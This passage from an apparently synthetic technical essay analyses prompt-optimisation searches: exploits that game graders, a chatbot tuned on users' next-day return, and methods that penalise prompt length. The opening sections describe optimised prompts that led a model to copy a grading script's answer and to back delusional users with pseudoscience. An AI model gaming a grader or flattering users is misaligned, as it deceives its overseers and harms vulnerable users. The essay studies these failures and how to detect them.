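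Deletion didn't remove the behaviour completely, though part of the remaining 25 per cent may come from the task model itself, which was overconfident even before the search. Leftover phrases can also encourage an exploit without stating it. In one multiple-choice prompt, describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often. In the task about delusional users, an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" led the model to support their beliefs with pseudoscience.

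The results also depended on whether Gemini was given the specific exploit to look for. When it had only a general definition of reward hacking, the word-chain results hardly changed, with a true reward of 0.41 and an exploit rate of 43 per cent. It left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user asks for a critique. A prompt reviewer therefore needs to know what users ask for as well as what the prompt contains. On the other two tasks, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

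### Why surplus text makes exploits harder to find

The word-chain prompt has 1,787 characters, and the two sentences that forbid self-doubt take up 107 of them, or 6 per cent. Most of the rest is advice about linking words, examples of good and bad phrases, and an answer template. In the version shortened to 663 characters, the same two sentences make up 16 per cent of the text.

Besides adding length, the other rules in a prompt can also make an odd one look normal. The shop's owner would question "If the message ends in [R]" in a prompt of three sentences, but among 30 rules about exchanges, vouchers and lost parcels, it looks like one more shop convention.

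This argument is reasonable, but Biddulph and Carroll didn't test whether people find exploits sooner in shorter prompts. Their language-model monitor, which had a description of what to look for, found the exploit in all but one of the prompts they later shortened. It did just as well after they cut the prompts to less than half their length. Shortening a prompt by score is therefore a useful step before a review, because it removes distractions and leaves the lines that increase the reward, but someone still has to read those lines.

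### A chatbot tuned on next-day return

The reward is clearly wrong in the case of the planted answers, but a proxy that probably does track what the user wants, at least to some extent, is harder to judge. Zhu and colleagues used SAGE, the optimiser whose agents analyse errors with code, on the prompt of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Most of the researchers work at Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. They optimised for the share of users who came back the next day, as a stand-in for benefit.

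The team ran eight cycles. In each, SAGE analysed recent conversations and wrote candidate prompts, which clinical experts reviewed. The team then randomly assigned users to the current prompt or one of up to three candidates for about 48 hours. It promoted the candidate with the largest gain in next-day return, provided that candidate did no worse on automated checks for unsafe replies and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

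Seven cycles produced a winner, and the measured gains compound to a relative gain of 29.4 per cent. If 40 users in 100 had returned before, about 52 would return afterwards.

That figure is too high for the same reason that a winning validation score is: luck helped to pick the winner. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each measured gain towards the average of all 19 candidates, 1.02 per cent:

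adjusted gain = 1.02 + b · (measured gain − 1.02), where b = 1.88² / (1.88² + s²)

Here 1.88 is the estimated spread of the candidates' true effects and s is the standard error of the measurement, both in percentage terms. In the first cycle, the measured gain was 5.91 per cent with a standard error of 5.00, which gives b = 0.12 and an adjusted gain of only 1.63 per cent. The adjusted gains compound to 13.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.4 to 22.7. A simulation of the selection process gave a similar figure, 11.1 per cent.

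So Ash's users probably did return more often, but by less than half as much as the raw figure suggests. The correction accounts only for luck, so it improves the estimate of next-day return but doesn't show whether returning users were better off.

The checks led the team to reject a candidate prompt in the fourth cycle. The prompt included an instruction to keep replies brief, and its effect on return was acceptable, but 13.8 per cent of its messages were sycophantic, compared with 2.7 per cent under the current prompt. A search on return alone might have promoted it, and a search that rewarded short answers would have been even more likely to.

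Many of the winning instructions also look like good practice, such as letting the user decide how deep a conversation goes, respecting a request to drop a subject, and giving practical advice to someone who asks for it. "Honest over agreeable", the change promoted in the fifth cycle, was one of only two changes whose gain was clear on its own. None of these instructions resembles Biddulph and Carroll's prompts, which called for crude agreement.

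Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using return as the proxy. Ash's software records it automatically, whereas symptom questionnaires burden users, and many stop filling them in. Earlier research on Ash found that people who used it more also improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. And a chatbot can't help people who don't come back, so the researchers consider adoption the main obstacle for now.

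The link with the PHQ-9 is the strongest of these reasons, but it doesn't show that raising return improves symptoms. People who are already recovering, or are more determined to recover, may use the chatbot more. Even if use did help under the old prompt, a new prompt could bring people back for another reason, such as a more entertaining style or growing dependence on the chatbot. Some users might also stop returning because they feel better. The safety and sycophancy checks would catch some harmful ways of raising return, but they don't measure recovery.

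Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that symptoms change too slowly to guide a 48-hour test. A longer trial could keep some users on the original prompt and compare their symptoms with everyone else's after a few months. They kept no such group because company policy forbids leaving users on a prompt that the company firmly believes is worse, a belief based largely on whether users return the next day.

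## Ways to make the search count length, and how each can fail

A prompt search ignores length because length isn't in its specification. Researchers have tried changing the score, limiting which prompts the search may return, giving the proposer different instructions, and adding conditions a revision must meet. Each change can shorten the text, but a badly chosen one removes text the user needs.

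### A fixed penalty on prompt length

The most direct change is to take points off for length. Zehle, Schlager and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, score a prompt p as

f_γ(p) = f(p) − γ · L(p) / L₀

Here f(p) is accuracy, L(p) is the number of tokens in the prompt, and L₀ is the length of the longest prompt in the starting pool. The weight on length, γ, is 0.05 by default, so a prompt as long as the longest starting prompt loses 5 percentage points.

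CAPO keeps a pool of ten prompts, each with up to five worked examples. In each round, a language model merges pairs of instructions and rephrases the results, and the program may add or remove an example at random. CAPO then scores old and new prompts on batches of 30 questions and drops those with clearly lower scores.

The choice of γ can decide the winner. The table shows the penalised scores of three invented prompts when L₀ is 500 tokens.

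| Prompt length | Accuracy (γ = 0) | Score at γ = 0.02 | Score at γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 80.0 | 79.2 | **78.0** |
| 500 tokens | 82.5 | **80.5** | 77.5 |
| 1,000 tokens | **84.0** | 80.0 | 74.0 |

Each weight leads the search to a different prompt, and the starting pool also affects the choice. If the pool's longest prompt had 2,000 tokens instead of 500, the search would pick the 1,000-token prompt at the default weight. CAPO gives each starting prompt a random number of worked examples, so the penalty per token depends partly on chance.

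A user who knows the value v of a correct answer can make the penalty match the real cost of input by setting γ = w_in · L₀ / v. At Claude Fable 5.2's input price of $8 per million tokens, 500 tokens cost 0.4 cents, so the default weight suits someone who values a correct answer at 8 cents. For a business that values one at $1, γ should be 0.004, and the search would again choose the 1,000-token prompt. The default is probably much too strict for many commercial uses.

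The penalty didn't reliably shorten the final prompts. Zehle and colleagues ran CAPO with and without it on Llama-3.3-70B, three times each. On AG News, where the model sorts news articles into four topics, the best prompts averaged 481 words with the penalty and 297 without it. On GSM8K's maths problems, they averaged 110 words with it and 128 without. Larger penalties did make the average prompt length across the whole pool fall during the search, but the best prompt in a pool isn't necessarily of typical length.

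Worked examples may explain part of this. They made up 66 per cent of the tokens in CAPO's prompts on average, so adding or removing one example can change the length more than many small cuts elsewhere. The penalty also doesn't affect what the proposer writes. CAPO instructs the proposer to merge two prompts and keep the main features of both, and the proposer sometimes just joined them. Even without worked examples, CAPO's prompts were two to three times as long as those of EvoPrompt, the older optimiser it builds on, which has no length penalty.

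The penalty had little measurable effect on accuracy. As γ rose from 0 to 0.1, average accuracy on the two tasks stayed between 81.3 and 82.4 per cent, though a loss of one point could easily go undetected with three runs per setting.

Zehle and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty leaves out the length of the answers. Asking the model to think step by step takes about four tokens, so with an L₀ of 500 the penalty is 0.04 points, however much reasoning the request produces. The penalty can even lead the search to a more expensive prompt. If the search replaces 100 tokens of rules with a short request that produces 100 more tokens of reasoning, then at Claude Fable 5.2's prices the change saves about 80 cents per 1,000 calls on input and adds $4 on output.

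### Cost as a separate objective

MO-CAPO, Büssing and colleagues' multi-objective version of CAPO, counts tokens in the answers as well as the prompt. Its cost objective is the average weighted sum of input and output tokens, w_in · t_in + w_out · t_out, which it keeps separate from accuracy. The search returns a Pareto front of prompts, and the user picks one afterwards.

Suppose a search for the shop finds these four prompts.

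| Prompt | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| P | 78% | $2 |
| Q | 82% | $3 |
| R | 83% | $9 |
| S | 81% | $5 |

Q is cheaper and more accurate than S, so S isn't on the front. Q gets 40 more correct answers than P for an extra $1, or 2.5 cents each. R gets ten more than Q for an extra $6, or 60 cents each. A shop that values a correct answer at 10 cents should choose Q, and one that values it at $1 should choose R. The owner can see these prices before deciding, which is easier than choosing a weight in advance.

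The search first scores its starting prompts on one batch of 30 questions. The prompts that no other prompt beats form the front. The search then writes new prompts by merging and rephrasing, as CAPO does, and favours parents from the front.

The program tests each new prompt on one batch of questions at a time. At certain points it compares the new prompt with the front member closest to it in cost and accuracy. If that member is at least as good on both and better on one, the program stops testing the new prompt. A prompt that is still being tested after all the batches used for the front can join the front, and the program then removes any member it beats. The program also gradually tests the front members on more batches, which improves the evidence about them.

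With early stopping, the search tested new prompts on about 90 questions on average instead of the full 300, and it could try up to 5.7 times as many prompts as a similar method without early stopping.

Counting cost didn't noticeably reduce the best accuracy. Büssing and colleagues tested three models on four tasks and took the prompt from each front that scored highest during the search. Those prompts averaged 71.0 per cent on the test questions, compared with 70.7 for CAPO and 67.2 for GEPA, and the differences were not statistically significant. This result is plausible because the most accurate prompt stays on the front whatever its cost.

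The test could have missed a modest loss or gain in accuracy, though. With six methods and 12 combinations of model and task, it counted two methods as different only if their average ranks were at least about 2.2 places apart.

A front also depends on the prices used to build it. Suppose two prompts are equally accurate. One has 1,000 tokens of instructions and draws 50-token answers, while the other has 300 tokens of instructions and draws 100-token answers. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, they cost $10.00 and $6.40 per 1,000 calls, so the search would discard the first. If the provider stores the instructions and charges $0.20 per million tokens to read them, the costs are $2.20 and $4.06, and the discarded prompt is the cheaper one. Treating input and output as separate objectives, which Büssing and colleagues suggest for future work, would keep both.

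A prompt can also reach the Pareto front by luck, since it only has to appear accurate for its length. Büssing and colleagues checked the fronts on test questions and found that most generalized well, with exceptions on AG News and a set of programming problems.

### Hard caps

A cap rules out prompts above a set length without requiring a penalty for each token. Liu and colleagues tried this with GEPA by telling the proposer to be compact and setting a limit of 1.2 times the length of the starting prompt. Across seven benchmarks, the average prompt shrank by 38 per cent, from 1,878 to 1,171 characters, and average accuracy went from 70.91 to 71.00 per cent. The table shows four of the benchmarks.

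| Task | GEPA | GEPA with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of tweets | 68.6%, 1,279 characters | 71.0%, 740 characters |
| Questions that need several facts (HotpotQA) | 44.0%, 2,845 characters | 39.8%, 751 characters |
| Inference with negation (ScoNe) | 85.0%, 1,948 characters | 86.8%, 1,171 characters |
| Requests with private details (PUPA) | 58.8%, 2,518 characters | 59.2%, 1,904 characters |

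Liu and colleagues present the length cap on GEPA as a failure because the shorter prompts were no more accurate. But for a user who wants to spend less, it is a success if prompts are 38 per cent shorter and equally accurate on average. Accuracy did fall by 4.2 points on HotpotQA, where the cap removed about three quarters of the text. Liu and colleagues argue that a cap makes GEPA drop rules without first determining which ones matter. This may explain the loss on HotpotQA, although they ran the capped version only once.

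The reported lengths also don't fit the stated limit. The starting prompt for PUPA had 67 characters, so the limit should have been about 80, but the final prompt had 1,904. On HotpotQA the limit should have been about 107 characters, but the final prompt had 751. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of moderate pressure to be brief than about those of a strict cap.

Once the shop's prompt reaches a strict cap, the proposer can add a rule only by removing or shortening another. If the cap leaves room for 20 rules and the shop has 30 independent conventions, the prompt must omit ten, even if the benefit of each would far outweigh its added length. A cap that is too loose has no effect until the prompt reaches it.

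### Merging and removing rules

Another approach is to ask the proposer for better edits. ESPO, Liu and colleagues' optimiser, writes candidate prompts in four ways. It revises the prompt to address each group of errors, merges overlapping rules without making the prompt longer, softens or removes rules that apply too often, and adds facts from the training examples. It then spends two rounds combining and refining the best candidates. When it has to drop candidates with the same score, it drops the longer ones first, whereas GEPA would reject a shorter rewrite that only ties with its parent.

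When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the task model and the proposer, ESPO reached an average accuracy of 74.67 per cent with prompts of 1,004 characters, while GEPA reached 70.91 per cent with prompts of 1,878 characters. With four other task models, ESPO's prompts were again about half as long as GEPA's, and its average accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher.

These searches began from deliberately bad prompts, which averaged 31 per cent accuracy. The one for PUPA told the model to refuse to answer, and the one for tweets told it to lean towards "negative". Few users would begin with such prompts, so Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with competent ones that scored 62.6 per cent. From these, ESPO reached 75.9 per cent and GEPA 71.1. About a third of that gap came from PUPA, where GEPA didn't improve on the starting prompt. ESPO therefore also leads in accuracy when the starting prompts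 are competent, but the figure of 1,004 characters comes from the searches that began with bad ones.

It isn't clear that merging and removing rules made the prompts shorter. When Liu and colleagues added only the four kinds of edit to GEPA, its average prompt grew slightly, to 1,924 characters. Adding only ESPO's method of choosing the final prompt gave an average of 1,816. Only the full combination came close to 1,000, and Liu and colleagues conclude that all the parts are necessary. ESPO's prompts may also be shorter because it revises them in only a few rounds. If each revision tends to add text, a search with fewer revisions will end with shorter prompts, whatever edits it makes.

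Merging can also lose information. The shop's rules about refunds and exchanges could become "Choose the label for what the customer wants done". That is shorter and sounds right, but it omits the fact that this shop files exchanges under "other".

### Resampling the same 30 examples

ESPO chooses its final prompt by resampling the validation set. It draws 30 questions at random, with replacement, from the set's 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and records which candidate prompt does best on them. It repeats this 20 times and returns the candidate with the most wins, or the shorter one if there is a tie.

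Liu and colleagues give a bound on how much accuracy the search loses by picking the wrong candidate. With K ways of writing candidates, n validation questions and B resamples, the loss is at most of the order of

√(ln K / (n · B))

This formula can't be right, because it implies that resampling more could make the loss as small as desired without collecting any new questions. With one validation question, every resample is the same question, so a million resamples provide no more information than one.

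The proof wrongly assumes that each resample is an independent vote that goes to the truly best candidate with a probability p₁ above one half. Under that assumption, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most e^(−2B(p₁ − 1/2)²), which shrinks quickly as B grows. But the votes are independent only once the 30 questions are fixed, and p₁ then depends on which questions they are. If those questions favour a worse candidate, p₁ can be below one half, and more resamples then make the wrong choice more likely.

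Suppose one prompt is truly 3 points better than another, and on 20 per cent of questions one is right and the other is wrong. On 30 questions, the worse prompt will score higher about 28 per cent of the time, and the two will tie about 15 per cent of the time. With two candidates and unlimited resamples, the prompt that scored higher on the original 30 questions always wins the vote, so the worse prompt still wins at least 28 per cent of the time.

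With 20 resamples and four kinds of edit, the formula gives a loss about 3.8 times smaller than without resampling. Getting the same improvement from real data would take about 430 validation questions instead of 30. But Liu and colleagues describe the theorem as an explanation of their design, not a tight guarantee, and acknowledge that they haven't confirmed the assumption about p₁ for each task.

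With more than two candidates, resampling can change the choice, but not always for the better. Two good prompts that behave almost identically may split the wins between them and lose to a slightly worse third prompt. On the tweets, ESPO picked a 774-character prompt with 20 resamples, but would have picked a 1,214-character one without them. The shorter prompt also scored one point higher on the test, a difference of only five tweets out of 500. One task isn't enough to conclude that resampling generally favours short prompts.

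Resampling is more useful as a warning that the data barely separate the leading prompt from the others. If that prompt wins only eight of 20 resamples, the user might reasonably take the shortest of the close contenders. This still requires a decent sample. With 30 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two prompts above is about 8 points, so a short prompt could look close to the best and be much worse.

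### Asking for minimal changes

In PrefPO-Minimal, Singhal and colleagues told the proposer to change the prompt as little as possible. Prompts grew to 2.2 times their original length instead of 4.7 times, but the share of requests that passed all 20 runs was 75.7 per cent instead of 82.4 per cent.

The strict pass rate probably overstates the loss most users would notice. A prompt that succeeds 99 per cent of the time passes all 20 runs about 82 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 97 per cent of the time does so only about 54 per cent of the time. The minimal version succeeded in 88.7 per cent of single runs and the standard one in 91.5 per cent. Whether halving the prompt is worth losing 2.8 percentage points depends on how serious a failure would be.

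Asking for minimal changes keeps the new prompt close to the old one, but not necessarily short. If the shop starts with a page of obsolete rules, deleting half of them is a much larger change than adding a sentence. Asking for minimal changes also makes a bad starting prompt harder to fix, since a few small edits won't turn "Refuse to answer" into useful instructions. The method therefore suits a prompt that someone has already written carefully, such as the requests in this experiment, better than one that needs rebuilding.

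### Gates that reject revisions

A gate is a condition that a prompt must meet however accurate it is. Han and Kim tested two gates in their preregistered study of requirements that the score ignores. Both gates required answers of at most 20 words, among other things. Neither limited the length of the prompt, but they show what can happen when a designer adds strict conditions to a search.

After the search, the selection gate checked up to three of the best candidates from each run and accepted only those that caused no net increase in violations of any requirement. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 candidates from nine runs and returned the original prompt each time. Accuracy fell back to 18.7 per cent, whereas the searches without a gate had raised it to between 41 and 54 per cent.

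Most of those violations came from responses that the 200-token limit had cut off. The gate correctly flagged many responses as unusable, but rejecting every prompt was wasteful when a higher limit would have solved the problem.

The rule was also too strict for the size of the sample. In three of the HotpotQA runs, the original prompt failed the gate when Han and Kim tested it against its own earlier results, because one or two answers had changed. Adding conditions makes such chance failures more likely. If a candidate that is just as good as the original has a 40 per cent chance of failing each of four independent conditions, only 13 per cent of such candidates would pass all four. A gate should either tolerate small chance differences or use enough questions that they have little effect on the result.

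During the search, the in-loop gate gave a score of zero to any answer that broke a requirement, and the proposer received a description of the violation. With GEPA, the share of HotpotQA answers in strictly valid JSON rose from 19 to 74 per cent, but accuracy fell from 53.6 to 47.4 per cent. With TextGrad, the share of valid answers rose from 64 to 78 per cent, and accuracy fell from 51.7 to 37.7 per cent.

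MIPROv2 returned the original prompt in all six of its question-answering runs with this gate. The original prompt broke the format rule on more than 90 per cent of answers, mostly by putting formatting marks around the JSON, so its score under the gate was close to zero. Han and Kim couldn't determine why MIPROv2 found nothing better. Perhaps so many candidates also scored close to zero that the search had little basis for choosing among them. A score that took off a few points for each violation would have made candidates easier to tell apart.

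A limit on average answer length is subject to sampling error, because answers vary in length from question to question and a few very long ones can change the average. Prompt length doesn't have this problem, since counting a prompt's tokens gives its exact length.

### Searching for shorter reasoning

Other researchers make short reasoning an aim of the search. *PREMISE* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2025) uses a method similar to TextGrad, with one written comment on correctness and another on length. A weight λ is meant to balance the two, but a written comment can't be multiplied by a number, so λ can only roughly guide emphasis and can't set a fixed penalty per token.

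The table compares a plain step-by-step prompt with a PREMISE prompt on three reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025.

| Model and task | Plain prompt: reasoning + reply tokens | PREMISE: reasoning + reply tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GSM8K | 1,023 + 230 | 218 + 49 | 94% → 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GSM8K | 937 + 303 | 410 + 29 | 96% → 95% |
| OpenAI o1, GSM8K | 249 + 114 | 1,012 + 35 | 96% → 97% |
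| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MATH-500 | 4,389 + 477 | 3,430 + 79 | 97% → 96% |

On the easy GSM8K problems, Claude's total output fell by 79 per cent with no loss of accuracy. On the harder MATH-500 problems it fell by 28 per cent, perhaps because more of the reasoning was necessary. The instructions became much longer, and Claude's input on GSM8K rose from 74 tokens to 650. Because output tokens cost more than input tokens, the price per question still fell from 1.9 cents to 0.6 cents.

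With o1, the method shortened the visible reply but made the hidden reasoning four times as long, which raised the cost per question from 2.3 cents to 7.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that o1 doesn't follow requests for concise reasoning as reliably as the other models do. A prompt that shortens reasoning in one model can lengthen it in another, so a team has to measure the effect again when it changes models.

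Yu and colleagues also ran the search with one aim at a time. Searching for accuracy alone raised accuracy slightly but used more tokens for both the prompt and the reasoning. Searching for brevity alone used the fewest tokens but lowered accuracy by about four points.

The combined search's effect on hard problems is less certain. Yu and colleagues write that Gemini's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 14 points to 82 per cent because the model left out necessary steps, but their results table lists 96 per cent. The two figures lead to opposite conclusions about whether the prompt was safe to use on MATH-500.

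MO-CAPO, a newer method from 2026, measures output tokens directly instead of relying on comments, and counts them against a prompt. But when its developers stopped counting them, answer length hardly changed on GSM8K, and the change on the other task was too variable to interpret. Penalizing long reasoning doesn't help much if the search finds few prompts that change its length.

### Length as a new proxy

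A user who asks for fewer tokens usually wants lower bills, faster answers or a prompt that is easier to maintain. Token count is only a stand-in for these goals, so a search can exploit it just as it can exploit accuracy.

The most obvious failure is that a length penalty removes rules that rarely apply. Suppose one message in 5,000 reports a dangerous product, and mislabelling it costs the shop $500. A 50-token rule that prevents the mistake saves about $100 per 1,000 messages and costs 40 cents. With CAPO's default weight and an L₀ of 500, deleting the rule reduces the length penalty by half a point and lowers accuracy by only 0.02 points. A validation set of 300 messages would probably contain no such report, so even that loss wouldn't appear in the score.

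A better penalty per token wouldn't fix this, because the score still counts every mistake equally. The shop could give more weight to rare cases where mistakes are serious, and add examples of them to the validation set. Or it could put the safety rule in a part of the prompt that the proposer can't edit, and let the search shorten the rest.

Averages cause a similar problem for reasoning. Suppose a tenth of the shop's messages contain two requests, and 100 tokens of reasoning raise accuracy on those from 50 to 90 per cent but make no difference to the others. Overall accuracy rises by 4 points. If the score drops by a point for every 20 output tokens, the reasoning lowers the score by 5 points, more than it adds, so the search removes it. Half the messages with two requests then get the wrong label, though overall accuracy falls by only 4 points. Prompting for reasoning only when a message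 contains two requests could keep the gain with about a tenth of the reasoning tokens, if the task model can identify those messages.

A length penalty can also favour exploits, since many of them are short. If the nine-word rule about [R] codes raises the validation score as much as several legitimate rules together, penalising length makes the search even more likely to select it.

The count can be incomplete. Abbreviations and symbols may reduce the number of tokens while making a prompt harder for people to check. A search that counts only the instructions can shift length into worked examples or answers. Counting only visible replies can also mislead. On GSM8K, o1's visible replies shrank by 69 per cent, from 114 tokens to 35, but its total output, including hidden reasoning, nearly tripled, from 363 tokens to 1,047.
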